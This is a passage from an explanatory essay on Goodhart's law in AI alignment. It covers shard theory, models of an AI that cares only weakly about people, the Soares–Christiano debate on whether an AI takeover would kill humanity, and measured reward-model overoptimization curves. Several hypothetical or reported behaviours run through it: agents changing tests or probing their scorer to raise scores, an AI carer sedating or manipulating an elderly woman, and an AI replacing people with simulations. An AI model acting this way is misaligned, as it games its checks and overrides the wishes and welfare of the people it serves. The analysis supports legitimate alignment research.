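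| The AI acts on its own values | Turner: moderate to hard. Shah: hard | Turner: hard. Shah: hard |

Shah did not think this resolved the matter, since he still couldn't tell which designs counted as grader-optimizers. But if the table is roughly right, both of them thought an AI with its own values would be easier to get good results from. They disagreed mainly about how hard it would be to make. Turner thought it would be much easier to make than an AI that seeks high marks, and Shah thought the two would be about equally hard.

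### Would an AI turn its shards into a single goal?

Turner's argument assumes that the AI keeps its values as shards, but one commenter on his essay doubts that a very capable AI would. Suppose value-child moves to a tropical island with a grandmother who never disciplines him and is always baking cakes. His classes are now recorded videos that he can put off forever. His old habits of hard work are little use because the situations that triggered them never occur. But he can notice that he values hard work, adopt it as a conscious goal, and figure out how to achieve it on the island.

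According to the commenter, this ability makes people effective in new places, and capable AIs will have it too. An AI would study its own shards, work out what each one is for, and eventually combine them into a single goal that it can maximize. The commenter expects Goodhart's law to return at that point. For example, a kind person who dislikes killing, likes to cheer people up, and tries to be a good friend may decide that these values amount to utilitarianism, and then do something terrible for the greater good.

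*Value Formation* describes how training might lead to this result. The agent starts with many simple heuristics, each favoring certain actions in certain situations. Training then adds a general-purpose planner. Connecting the planner directly to the training objective would cut it off from the practical knowledge in the heuristics. Because training makes only small changes that help immediately, it doesn't make that connection, and the heuristics determine the planner's tasks instead.

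Over time, the planner works out the purpose of each heuristic, for example by imagining different situations and observing what the heuristic recommends. It could easily summarize a heuristic that picks good chess moves as "win at chess". Once it has many such summaries, it has several reasons to combine them into one goal. An agent that keeps switching goals works against itself, consulting a long list of goals takes time, and a single goal is easier to apply in unfamiliar situations.

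Suppose the AI in the old person's kitchen has three tendencies. It suggests a phone call when she sounds lonely, dims the lights before bedtime, and stops asking questions when she wants to be left alone. It might summarize all three as "keep her content". This goal would have called for the same actions in every case so far, but it also calls for the sedative, which none of the three tendencies would have led to. Like the examples of smiling faces, the AI's past behaviour is ambiguous because several goals fit it equally well.

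Another commenter replied that shards would still control the AI's decisions, because the AI needs shards both to adopt an explicit goal and to keep acting on it. Few children who care about not killing people and being a good friend give up these values when they later adopt a broader moral theory. Even people who call themselves utilitarians make most of their decisions as before. On this view, the shards would lead the AI to reject any explicit goal that it could foresee having terrible results, so such a goal would only be a rule of thumb for making trade-offs.

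That protection works only if the AI predicts a plan's results in enough detail to activate the relevant shards. The first commenter gives the example of someone afraid of spiders who agrees to sleep in a haunted house to win a bet. The person never imagines the night in enough detail to think of spiders, so the fear doesn't influence the decision. Likewise, an AI's tendency to respect people's wishes could have no effect on its decision about a plan whose description doesn't mention anyone's wishes. The fact that most people keep their childhood values is also only modest reassurance, because people are limited in how much they can rewrite their own motives, and an AI that can retrain itself may not be.

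Turner also imagines Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, objecting that an AI that keeps getting smarter will consider more options, which would bring the curse back. Turner answers that an AI that cares about diamonds won't want to become "smarter" in a way that leads it to delude itself, because it would then make fewer diamonds. The imaginary Soares concludes that the AI would have to solve the alignment problem for its successors. Turner agrees but thinks the AI would have advantages that human developers lack, and expects it to succeed.

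### Errors by the AI's standard and by ours

All these safeguards protect an agent from what it would itself regard as a mistake. Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, argued that they leave the original problem in place. Suppose a programmer wants an AI to make diamonds. With a grader, the danger is that the grader's idea of a diamond differs from the programmer's, and without one, the same danger applies to the AI's own idea. If the AI's idea does differ, it may find what it considers a brilliant new way to make diamonds, and the programmer will see it as exploiting a loophole. Byrnes thinks the conflict seems to disappear in Turner's account only because the account leaves out the programmer.

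Arbital distinguishes a third quantity, T, from U and V. T is the target the developers formally gave the AI, hoping it would match V. U is the AI's current estimate of T. As the AI learns more, U gets closer to T, but nothing brings T closer to V.

An AI with shards has no formal target, and Turner denies that its shards point to any hidden ideal. But we can still ask what the AI would choose if it made no mistakes by its own standard. If we let T stand for that standard, its options for looking after someone might look like this:

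| Plan | The AI's estimate (U) | Value by the AI's own standard (T) | True welfare (V) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular calls and visits | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| A plan that confuses the AI's evaluation | 20 | 1 | 1 |
| Permanent mild sedation | 12 | 12 | −8 |

An AI that trusts its estimates chooses the confusing plan, which does little good but no harm. A reflective AI realizes that it has overestimated this plan, rejects it, and chooses sedation, which is much worse for the person but excellent by the AI's own standard. If that standard had matched true welfare, the same reflection would have led the AI to choose the calls and visits. So whether reflection helps people depends on how good the AI's standard already is.

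The same problem affects attempts to make an AI cautious by leaving it uncertain about what people value. In Arbital's example, developers tell an AI that human values are whatever a certain rule extracts from human brains. At first the AI knows little about brains, so it treats people's behaviour as evidence and listens when they tell it not to kill the cat. Later it scans a brain in complete detail and finds that, according to the rule, people most want heroin. It is no longer uncertain, so it learns nothing new when people shout "stop!" The rule was wrong from the start, but the AI's uncertainty had kept it from acting on the error.

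Turner later talked with Byrnes and concluded that much of their apparent disagreement came from his own unclear writing. He clarified that he objects to an AI whose main aim is the grader's output, not to every AI that contains a grader. In a footnote, he also rejects the idea that an AI with values slightly different from ours is searching for the places where they differ. For example, if his child likes mocha and he likes latte, the child isn't looking for drinks that Turner will find disappointing.

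Turner is right about the child's motive, but Yudkowsky's argument does not require a bad motive. Any search for a high T will tend to favour plans for which T is higher than V, just as a search for a high U favours overestimates. The harm depends on how large the differences get and how far the search goes. Choosing from a café menu, for example, does little harm because there are perhaps twenty drinks and none of them is a disaster for someone who prefers latte.

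Turner also considers two people who are obsessed with diamonds but differ slightly, one preferring pink diamonds and the other white. He expects that superintelligent versions of both would make diamonds, whereas an AI that wanted high evaluations of its diamond-making would not. A commenter on the Arbital article has a similar intuition that friends share much the same concepts and differ only in how much importance they give to each. In the earlier example, halving the weight on beauty was a difference of this kind, and it reduced welfare by less than 3 percent. If an AI's idea of a good life differed from ours only in such weights, Turner's optimism would be reasonable.

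But the AI might instead disagree with us about what the concepts mean in strange cases. Another commenter on Turner's essay thinks an AI with a "value humans" shard might keep everyone alive but comatose, or kill everyone and carefully preserve their history. The AI could do either without fooling itself, because "valuing humans" is vague and training may not have settled what it means in such cases. The commenter also worries that slightly strengthening one shard could suddenly make a horrifying plan attractive to the AI. Turner agrees that such sudden changes are a serious danger, but he thinks many other changes would be harmless and wants to find out which ones are dangerous.

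Researchers could in principle find out whether an AI would look for weaknesses in its own evaluations, or combine its shards into one goal, by studying the AI alone. To find out whether its idea of a good life is close enough to ours, they would also have to know what is good for people and check that the AI's idea matches it for the plans its search would actually reach. Turner has a strong case that an AI needn't work against its own values. Shah's question about almost-value-child and Byrnes's objection are about whether those values would be the right ones, which a better design for planning doesn't settle.

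### Do trained agents pursue the score or the task?

If an agent in a security evaluation tried to find out how the scorer worked instead of doing the task, it would be acting much as Turner expected of an agent whose training had taught it to think about its grader. Marklund and colleagues mention a less clear case, in which coding agents changed tests to improve their results. Such an agent might want a high score, but it might also have learned to value passing tests, or have picked up a habit that worked in training.

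Researchers could tell these apart by giving an agent a task it can finish properly and a way to get full marks without finishing it. They could then tell it that the marks won't count and see whether it still does the work, which it should do if it cares about the task but not if it cares only about its score. The agent might not believe them, however, so they would need to look for the same preference in many different settings.

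Even a clear result would be only indirect evidence about how an AI would treat human welfare. A coding task has a scorer, which the agent often knows about, but a person's life has one only if developers build it, as they do when they train a system on its users' approval. If shard theory is right, an agent might also chase scores in tests but act on different motives when it talks to a lonely person. And an agent that showed no interest in its scorer could still sincerely pursue a wrong idea of what makes a life go well.

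## Does it matter that the AI cares about people only weakly?

An AI that cares about people only weakly may still optimize its proxy for their welfare strongly, so a slightly wrong idea of a good life could still be harmful. The error might seem fairly harmless because the AI would spend most of its effort on other things, and so perhaps wouldn't push very hard on the proxy. Also, if the AI controlled vast resources, even a billionth of them could keep everyone alive in comfort.

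### A small share of a large budget

As an illustration, suppose an AI has a budget B. It spends h on people and the rest on its other goals, and each unit it spends on people buys e units of proxy score. It gives people's welfare a weight w between 0 and 1, and maximizes

(1−w)·ln(B − h) + w·ln(e·h)

Since ln(e·h) equals ln e + ln h, the AI can choose e and h separately. At the best h, spending one more unit on people adds as much value as spending it on anything else, so w/h = (1−w)/(B−h), which gives h = wB. The term w·ln e increases with e whenever w is above zero, so the AI picks the option with the highest e. The weight therefore determines how much the AI spends on people, but not which version of "welfare" it buys.

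With a budget of a trillion units and a weight of one billionth, the AI spends 1,000 units on people. Suppose that it has these options, with invented scores:

| What the AI could pay for | Proxy score per unit (e) | Score from 1,000 units |
|---|---|---|
| Existing people, left free | 1 | 1,000 |
| Existing people, altered to be content with little | 5 | 5,000 |
| Simulated people who are always content | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |

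The AI chooses simulated people over people alive today. If its weight on welfare were a tenth instead of a billionth, it would run a hundred million times as much simulation. The simulated people might have good lives, but the people alive today would still get nothing.

Real options could differ even more in the resources they use. Yudkowsky (2024), in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, considers a superintelligence that encloses the Sun in solar collectors. If it left a gap so that daylight still reached Earth, it would lose about 4.5 × 10^−10 of the Sun's output. But human bodies run on about 100 watts each, or 800 gigawatts for everyone, which is only about 2 × 10^−15 of the Sun's output. A sealed habitat would need more than 800 gigawatts because it has to grow food, but it would still use far less energy than daylight for a whole planet.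 If the AI's proxy only counts people who are alive and fed, the AI does better by choosing the habitat, however much weight it gives to people.

The logarithms in the model guarantee that the AI spends something on people, because a score of zero would be infinitely bad. Without them, the AI maximizes (1−w)·(B − h) + w·e·h and puts its whole budget wherever each unit adds the most to that total. At a weight of one billionth, it spends nothing on people unless e is above about a billion. Existing people wouldn't meet that threshold, but an imitation of them that needed few enough resources would, and the AI would then spend everything on the imitation.

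### When weak care means less pressure

The model assumes the AI gets its list of options without any effort. If finding better options takes effort, an AI that cares less will search less. Suppose e grows with the square root of s, the amount the AI spends on searching. For small w, the best s is then about wB/2, so reducing w by a factor of 1,000 reduces the search by about the same factor.

But the AI also searches more when its budget is larger. With a trillion units and a weight of one billionth, it spends about 500 units on searching. An AI that cared only about people would spend the same amount with a budget of 1,500 units. An AI that hardly cares about us but has a very large budget could therefore search as hard for a version of human welfare that uses few resources as a devoted AI with a much smaller budget. It might not even need to search, since it may already have learned to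 run simulations with few resources for some other purpose. Yudkowsky adds that a lazy AI might build tireless assistants, because that could be the way to get things done with the least effort.

Care could also work as a constraint. If the AI only has to keep the proxy score above some level m, it needs to spend m/e, so it still saves resources by choosing the highest e. A rule against altering or confining anyone without consent would exclude the altered people in the table however well they scored, but it wouldn't by itself stop the AI from taking the sunlight.

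A shard that is active only in certain contexts may not lead the AI to compare versions of welfare. If the shard responds to a person in distress, the AI helps that person without considering whether the money would be better spent on a thousand contented simulations. The same shard might have no influence when the AI decides how much of the Sun to use, because the engineering plan doesn't mention anyone in distress. Such care would be less likely to produce grotesque outcomes, but it could easily leave people neglected.

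The model also fails if the AI defers to what people say they want. Existing people would presumably refuse to be replaced, so a simulation would score nothing, however few resources it used. Much of the published dispute about slight care is over whether an AI that cared slightly about people would defer to them in this way.

### Would an AI care at all?

Yudkowsky responds to people who expect superintelligences to leave Earth alone because the solar system is so large. He compares Earth's share of the Sun's output to $77 of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion. Arnault can afford to give away $77, but he won't do it unless he wants to. If an AI wanted to keep people alive, the solar system wouldn't need to be large, so its size does almost nothing to make us safe.

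Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop RLHF, sees some hope in how little an AI would give up by sparing people. In a comment on Nate Soares's post *But why would the AI kill us?*, he guesses that killing everyone would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources. Keeping Earth habitable might delay its expansion by about a month. Even a tiny preference about what happens to people would therefore decide whether it killed them. Christiano points out that humanity would spend more than a trillionth of its resources, or about $100 a year, on many odd causes, such as respecting gods people are fairly sure don't exist.

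He still puts the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at around 50 percent, but he thinks complete indifference is one of the less likely reasons. For example, AIs might kill people while fighting each other. An AI that mildly liked people might not hold back to spare them if a delay of even a few days could lose it the war.

In the post, Soares says that making an AI care about people a tiny bit is "almost as hard as the entire alignment problem", if the care has to survive reflection and large increases in ability. But he also thinks an AI could well care a little about something similar to humans. If it then replaced us with an optimized facsimile, he would count that as killing us. So he and Christiano disagree more about what an AI's weak preference would be for than about whether it would have one.

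In the comments on Soares's *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, Christiano bases his case for slight kindness on humans, the only highly intelligent species we have observed. Humans have many varied preferences, including some concern for creatures too weak to offer anything in return. In Soares's summary, the argument starts with about a 50 percent chance that other minds share this concern, which details of human history might reduce to 10 percent, but not to 0.1 percent.

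According to Christiano, Yudkowsky replies that human kindness depended on many accidents, such as our need to trade favours and our use of empathy to predict one another. Christiano thinks that if so many different things made humans kinder, kindness can't be very hard to produce. AI training could also produce it, since developers train AIs to imitate people and reward them for being kind. This argument seems right, though one species is too little evidence for a precise estimate. The list of accidents doesn't justify near-certainty that an AI would have no kindness at all.

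Soares and Yudkowsky have a further objection that doesn't depend on that estimate. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, they distinguish an AI that has all human values at a low weight from one that has only fragments of them. They also argue that an AI's preferences would distort one another. People who want to preserve nature might still remove the parasites that eat animals alive if they could, and an AI that wanted to preserve humans would probably want to change them in some ways too.

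The budget model can include this kind of interaction. Suppose the AI is also curious, and people who spend their days in its experiments satisfy enough of that curiosity to offset half the resources they use. Each unit of proxy score then takes half as many net resources, which is equivalent to doubling e. As before, this makes the experimental subjects more attractive to the AI at every positive weight. An AI can therefore choose a worse life for people because of a preference unrelated to their welfare.

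### Caring about people or about what they want

In *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, Soares imagines an AI that fills galaxies with puppet shows. The puppets are vaguely human-shaped, and their dances satisfy drives that the AI learned in training, but nobody consciously experiences any of it. This AI has a preference about something that resembles people. In the model's terms, the puppets have a higher e than people do.

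Christiano thinks human kindness is different, because people care a little about actual cows getting what they want, not just about how cows look. If they cared only about the look, "highly optimized cow-shaped objects" might please them more than cows do. An AI that similarly cared about existing people getting what they want would have no reason to make puppets, because making one doesn't give any existing person what they want.

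Conitzer makes a similar distinction in a chapter that imagines humans who are aligned with ants. To count as aligned, the humans have to do what the ants would want, by the ants' own concepts, rather than what humans think is good for them. This can require more than carrying out simple requests. Conitzer finds one imagined version of alignment inadequate because the humans could have kept a disease from spreading if they had taken time to learn about the world.

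Soares doubts that even people are kind in Christiano's sense. He might pay $5 for all fish to have their preferences satisfied, but not if he could spend the same $5 on helping them ascend and learn the meaning of friendship. Christiano replies that if the fish strongly disliked this help, most people would try something else, though some utilitarians might go ahead anyway. He thinks that respecting someone's preferences usually includes respecting their autonomy, and that an AI could avoid doing something people consider as bad as death without having a perfect theory of what they want.

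Soares worries more about a series of steps that people accept one at a time than about a plan they would refuse outright. Because their preferences aren't very consistent, they might end up somewhere they would never have chosen. He also thinks it is easy to ruin people by giving them power before they have the wisdom to use it, for example by letting a teenager commit permanently to a foolish philosophy. Another commenter asks why someone worried about harming aliens in this way wouldn't just leave them alone.

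If an AI left people alone, that would support Christiano's claim that slight kindness could prevent an outcome as bad as murder. But neither he nor Soares would be satisfied with that outcome. Christiano also cares a great deal about humanity building a flourishing civilization, and Soares would regard a small, protected humanity as an enormous loss. They disagree about how an AI with only slight preferences about people would treat them. Soares said the exchange had moved him somewhat towards expecting an AI to keep and warp people rather than kill them.

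Oliver Habryka, another participant, expects an AI's kindness to change as the AI reflects on it. An AI might start out caring about the people who exist, then decide that its kindness was really for some idealized human, and have no particular reason to keep the existing people. One commenter objected that an AI with any kindness would avoid reflection that it could foresee ending in horror. Habryka answered that the result might horrify him but not the AI. He knows people who have reasoned their way to a form of utilitarianism that they fully endorse and he finds horrifying.

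Slight preferences could also be hostile. A commenter asked why an AI that gives a trillionth of its concern to people's wishes might not give another trillionth to exercising power over them. Christiano agreed that an AI could easily care about people in ways that conflict with what they want. He was arguing only against the claim that it wouldn't care either way. Very weak preferences could therefore lead to a worse outcome than indifference would, and the AI would need few resources to act on them, which makes this danger greater too.

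Caring about what people want does have one practical advantage over caring about the state they are in, because people can object. A cow can't explain what is wrong with its treatment, but the old person in the earlier example can refuse a sedative, and an AI that respects her wishes then won't give it to her. This protection is weaker if the AI can influence her wishes. It could spend weeks making sedation sound attractive until she asked for it, and sedating her would then be giving her what she wants. To rule this out, the AI would have to care about the wishes she had before it began persuading her, while still allowing her to change her mind for her own reasons.

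In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Soares and Yudkowsky accept that developers could in principle build an AI motivated to do what people mean, without listing every human value, but they doubt that present training methods could achieve this. The AI would still need the right idea of who counts as "humanity" and of what those people are trying to do. Soares and Yudkowsky consider it even more important that the AI let people correct it when they notice a mistake, and expect this willingness to be harder to maintain as the AI grows more capable.

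## How does the loss grow as optimization pressure rises?

When an AI optimizes a flawed proxy for human welfare, welfare may keep rising, in which case more optimization is welcome. If welfare rises and then falls, the AI should stop at the peak. If it falls from the start, the AI shouldn't optimize that proxy at all.

### Three curves

Under exponential reweighting, a simple rule determines which way welfare moves. When the pressure k increases slightly, options that score above the current average become more likely and the others less likely. The probability q(x) of each option changes at the rate q(x)·(U(x) − average U). Average V therefore changes at the rate

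average of V·(U − average U) = covariance of U and V

where the averages are over the options the AI is currently likely to choose. The covariance is positive if options with higher scores tend to be better for people, and welfare then rises. Options that the AI is still very unlikely to choose hardly affect the covariance, so it can be positive for a long time and then change sign.

If V and the proxy's error are independent and normally distributed, the covariance never changes sign, because reweighting shifts a normal distribution without changing its width. If each has a variance of 1, the average score is 2k and the average V is k. As in the earlier table for normal errors, welfare keeps rising, but it falls further behind both the score and the welfare an AI could achieve by aiming at V directly.

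Some inaccurate proxies don't cause even this loss. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that overstates the true value of every option by the same amount. Such a proxy still ranks the options correctly, so selecting on it does no harm.

Welfare rises and then falls if mild optimization finds good options but harder optimization finds bad ones that score even higher. This would happen with the AI carer's tally of signs if many of the highest-scoring plans involved sedatives.

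Welfare falls from the start if options with higher scores are already worse on the whole in the reference distribution. This happened in the earlier world with 4 units of happiness and 2 of beauty, because every gain in happiness required a larger loss of beauty.

### A railway junction

Cross and colleagues give an example that can produce both kinds of decline. Two trains approach a junction where an AI controls two switches. People would most like both trains to go straight. They would be less happy with one train turning, because turning slows it down. If both trains turn, they crash. The AI values every outcome correctly except the crash, which it considers perfect.

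| Switches | True value (V) | AI's value (U) |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0 | 1.0 |

Suppose that without optimization the crash has probability 0.001 and each of the other outcomes has probability 0.333. Exponential reweighting then gives the following results.

| Pressure (k) | Probability of a crash | Average U | Average V |
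|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.7% | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| 20 | 2.1% | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| 50 | 31% | 0.93 | 0.62 |
| 100 | 98.5% | 1.00 | 0.01 |

At first, the AI mostly learns to avoid unnecessary turns, which far outweighs the small increase in crash risk. Average V peaks at about k = 16.5. By then the AI rarely makes a train turn unnecessarily, so it has little left to gain, but the crash keeps getting more likely. Its odds relative to the best outcome grow by a factor of e^(0.1k), which is 148 at k = 50 and about 22,000 at k = 100.

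The loss relative to the best outcome shrinks from 0.23 at the start to 0.02 at the peak, then grows to 0.89. There is no loss relative to the starting point until about k = 48, when average V falls back to 0.67. Someone who watched only the AI's own score would see it improve throughout.

Making the crash rarer delays the decline but doesn't prevent it. If the crash has a starting probability of one in a million, average V peaks near k = 40, and the crash becomes more likely than not at about k = 127 instead of k = 58. Each further reduction by a factor of 1,000 delays that point by another 69 units of pressure. How much the AI overvalues the crash matters more. If the AI valued the crash at 0.91 instead of 1.0, a crash with the starting probability of 0.001 would become more likely than not only at about k = 580. If the AI valued it at 0.89, just below its value for the best outcome, enough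 optimization would eliminate the crash.

If all four outcomes are equally likely at the start, average V declines immediately, from 0.50 at k = 0 to 0.49 at k = 1, 0.38 at k = 5 and 0.26 at k = 10. With these values, the decline is immediate whenever the crash's starting probability is above 19 percent. The same proxy could therefore be useful to an AI that chooses among a signaller's usual settings and harmful to one that starts from random settings, a quarter of which cause a crash.

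### Can the curve turn more than once?

Welfare might also fall at first and then rise. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, call this "reward grokking" and list it alongside the three other shapes. Their main theorem is that for best-of-n and a broad class of similar methods, the true reward either moves in only one direction or reverses exactly once. If so, a developer who found a peak would know it was the only one.

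The theorem as stated is too general because it covers any bounded true reward. Suppose we rank plans by proxy score. The bottom 90 percent are useless (V = 0), the next 9 percent help people (V = 1), nearly all of the top 1 percent score well without helping anyone (V = 0), and the top 0.01 percent help people again (V = 1). The average V of the best of n plans is 0.09 at n = 1, 0.71 at n = 25, 0.06 at n = 500 and almost 1 at n = 100,000, so it turns twice as n grows. For best-of-n, the theorem holds if V turns at most once as the proxy score rises.

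That condition may fail for human welfare, because a proxy could have several flaws that matter at different levels of pressure. Welfare might recover from one decline and then fall again after developers have stopped watching. Developers have good reason to stop optimizing when measured welfare peaks, but a steady rise is weak evidence about what happens at untested levels of pressure.

### Why the curve turns when an agent acts step by step

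*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) explains the rise and fall geometrically. Its model is an agent that moves between a finite number of states and receives a reward for each action. We can describe the agent's behaviour by listing how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. The expected reward is the sum of each frequency times its reward. The lists that the agent can achieve form a polytope, a shape with flat sides and corners.

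An example with two dimensions is enough to show the effect. Suppose an assistant has ten hours a week to help an elderly woman. Each session of cheering her up takes two hours, and arranging each visit from a friend takes one. Sessions and visits are equally valuable, so V is their total, but the proxy counts only sessions. The assistant starts with two of each, which takes six hours.

It first uses the four spare hours for two more sessions, which raises V from 4 to 6. With no spare time left, it has to give up two visits for each further session. The proxy is highest with five sessions and no visits, where V has fallen to 5.

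If a session instead took one hour and a visit took two, the assistant would use its four spare hours for four more sessions, raising V from 4 to 8. It would then replace each visit with two sessions, raising V further to 10. The proxy and the starting point are the same in both cases, but V falls only in the first.

On a graph of sessions against visits, the direction that raises the proxy fastest is 45 degrees from the direction that raises V fastest. While the assistant has spare time, it can move in the proxy's direction, which also raises V. Once it runs out of time, it has to move along the edge of what is possible. Any movement at more than 90 degrees to V's direction lowers V. In the first case, the edge is 108 degrees from V's direction, so V falls. In the second case, the angle is only 72 degrees, so V keeps rising.

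A real agent meets many such limits. Each one turns the agent further from the proxy's direction, so the proxy rises more slowly and the risk that V will fall grows. This is why Karwowski and colleagues expect declines in V to become more likely with more optimization.

One study measured how often true reward rises and then falls as an agent optimizes a proxy harder. It used small simulated environments, including grids, trees and random networks of up to 512 states. Each had a randomly drawn true reward and proxies that ranged from close to it to unrelated. The pattern appeared in 19.3 percent of cases across 30,400 data points, and most of the declines were small. Declines were larger when the proxy was further from the true reward, and smaller when the agent gave less weight to later rewards.

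*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, calls the eventual decline "a structural guarantee". This is too strong, since four in five of these cases showed no rise and fall. The 19.3 percent figure also doesn't measure how likely a welfare proxy is to fail, because it depends on how the experimenters drew their random proxies, and a proxy learned from human judgements would have different errors.

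### Stopping before the decline

Karwowski and colleagues also derive a rule for when to stop, which requires an upper limit θ on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. If the agent is moving at an angle φ to the proxy's direction, the worst case is that the true reward's direction lies θ away on the opposite side of the proxy's direction. The angle between the agent's movement and the true reward is then φ + θ. True reward falls if this angle exceeds 90 degrees, which is equivalent to cos φ < sin θ. cos φ is easy to observe, because it is the proxy's gain per unit of movement divided by what that gain would be if no constraint blocked the agent. The agent should stop when this ratio drops below sin θ.

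For the assistant, θ is 45 degrees, so the threshold, sin θ, is 0.71. When it runs out of time in the first case, the ratio drops to 0.45, below the threshold, and it stops with V at its peak of 6. In the second case the ratio is 0.89, so it correctly continues to 10. If the developers knew only that the angle was at most 70 degrees, the threshold would be 0.94, and the assistant would stop at 8 in the second case, losing the last 2 units unnecessarily.

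Such losses were common in the experiments. The rule prevented a decline every time, but it lost between 10 and 44 percent of the true reward on average, depending on the environment. The loss was smallest in random networks and largest in a grid where the agent could slip off a cliff. When true reward would have declined, a rough linear fit suggests that stopping was worthwhile only if the decline would have exceeded about a fifth of the range between the worst and best policies.

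This may be worth accepting if the decline could be catastrophic. Finding θ is the harder problem. The paper suggests estimating it with expert judgement, but if the estimate is too low, the guarantee no longer holds. For human welfare, an estimate based on familiar situations could miss large errors elsewhere. The methods for capping pressure in later sections face a similar difficulty.

### The first measured curves

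*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton, then all at OpenAI, measured how the true score changes in language models as they are optimized. Asking people to judge every answer would have been too expensive, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. The gold model compared pairs of answers, and the researchers used 90,000 of these comparisons to train smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model's answers against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

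The gold score rose and then fell. Two formulas fit the curves well, where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model and the gold score starts at 0:

best-of-n: R = d·(α − β·d)

reinforcement learning: R = d·(α − β·ln d)

The coefficient α describes how quickly the gold score rises at first, and β describes how strongly the gains erode. The square root is a natural choice because the divergence in the normal model above is k², so d equals k, and both the score and V rise in proportion to d. A proxy with only the kind of error in that model would have a β of 0.

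For best-of-n, the formula puts the peak at d = α/(2β), with a height of α²/(4β). The gold score returns to its starting level at twice that distance, or four times the divergence. With invented coefficients of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gold score peaks at 1.25 after 6.25 nats and is back to 0 at 25 nats. For reinforcement learning, the gold score returns to its starting level at about 7.4 times the divergence of the peak. In both cases, optimizing somewhat past the peak loses little of the gain, but optimizing far past it loses all of it.

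The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using results up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. This is good evidence that the formula holds in that range. The formulas imply that the true score eventually falls without limit, but the experiments don't support extrapolating that far.

Larger reward models were more robust. For best-of-n, both coefficients changed smoothly with size, and for reinforcement learning, α stayed nearly constant while β fell. Halving β in the best-of-n formula doubles both the height of the peak and the distance at which it occurs. More training data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were hardly better than chance.

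Language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their peak gold scores at about the same divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was also about the same. The larger model gained less from optimization because it started from a higher level. These results are mildly reassuring, since a more capable model might be expected to exploit a proxy's flaws sooner, but the researchers compared only two sizes. They also warned that neither model was powerful enough to manipulate its reward model deliberately, and that their formulas might not hold for models that can.

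They attribute the decline mostly to extremal Goodhart. Among ordinary answers, for example, longer ones may tend to be better, so the reward model learns to prefer long answers. Optimization then produces answers so long that the extra length no longer helps. This explanation is plausible, but the curves alone can't confirm it, since other kinds of dependence between quality and the proxy's error could produce the same shape.

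### What newer experiments found

Later work has found a similar decline in methods that have no separate reward model. In direct preference optimization (DPO), developers train a language model directly on pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely. According to the survey by Wang and colleagues, Rafailov and others showed in 2024 that DPO and related methods also deteriorate at higher divergences, sometimes before the model has gone through its training data once. The problem remains without a reward model because the flawed proxy is then implicit in the model's own probabilities.

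*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* examined how the peak true score depends on the amount of preference data. Its gold model had 70 billion parameters, and the proxies had between 0.6 and 4 billion. As the number of comparisons M grew from 600 to 300,000, the best true score that selection could reach rose roughly in line with √(ln M). For the smallest proxy, ln M fit almost equally well, so the exact form is uncertain, but returns diminish quickly under both. If the square-root form continued to hold, a second gain as large as the one from that 500-fold increase would require a total of about 1.2 billion comparisons.

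The paper also derives an upper limit on the gain in true reward from a simple model with normally distributed rewards:

gain ≤ σ·√(2·min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

Here K is the divergence budget, σ is the standard deviation of true rewards, and p is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. With little data, the second term is smaller and a larger budget can't raise the limit. For M = 300,000 and p = 1, the limit stops rising at a budget of about 13 nats. The paper therefore recommends increasing the budget only in proportion to the logarithm of the amount of data.

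However, a shortage of data doesn't by itself explain why true reward falls. The proxy in the paper's proofs scores each response at its expected true reward given the data. Optimizing that proxy can stop raising the expected true reward, but it can't lower it. For the expected true reward to fall, the proxy's scores must differ from the expected values that the data supports.

Collecting new judgements during training can help, because people then judge the unusual answers that optimization has started to produce. In the reinforcement-learning formula, dividing a distance d into r equal rounds, with a fresh reward model for each, adds β·d·ln r to the final score if the coefficients stay the same. Three rounds would add 1.1·β·d, but a fourth would add only 0.29·β·d more. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested repeated retraining in simulations with a gold model. Over-optimization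 decreased with each round, but the improvements began to level off after three rounds, and some over-optimization always remained.

### More accurate judges can be worse to optimize

In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) found that proxies with a higher rate of agreement with the true score often don't withstand more optimization pressure. They studied language models that judge creative writing by reading two stories and naming the better one. Some judges reasoned in writing before answering, and others gave only a verdict. The gold judge was a larger model with 32 billion parameters, trained on pairs of stories ranked by Reddit votes.

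At every size, the judges that reasoned agreed with the gold judge on a fixed set of human stories more often than the judges that gave only a verdict. But when the researchers used the judges to train story-writing models, the verdict-only judges produced the higher peak in seven of eight matched comparisons. Some partly trained reasoning judges also gave better results than their later, more accurate versions.

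In one run, a reasoning judge with 4 billion parameters trained a writing model of the same size. The writer's gold Elo rating rose to 803 and then fell to 501. On the usual Elo scale, the gold judge would prefer a story from the peak to one from the end about 85 percent of the time. A judge without special training agreed with the gold judge on only 60 percent of the human stories, compared with 83 percent for the trained judge, but its writer had a slightly higher rating at the same point, 542.

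The results are direct evidence for the earlier worry that a proxy can do well on ordinary examples and badly under optimization. They don't show that reasoning makes a judge easier to exploit, because the two kinds of judge also had different training methods. A limited check with another gold judge was inconclusive.

Larger judges that gave only a verdict led to better stories, even when the judge was already bigger than the writer. This agrees with the 2022 results on reward model size. Increasing a judge's capacity seems a more dependable way to make it robust than training it to maximize its score on a fixed test.

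### When the true score is also a model

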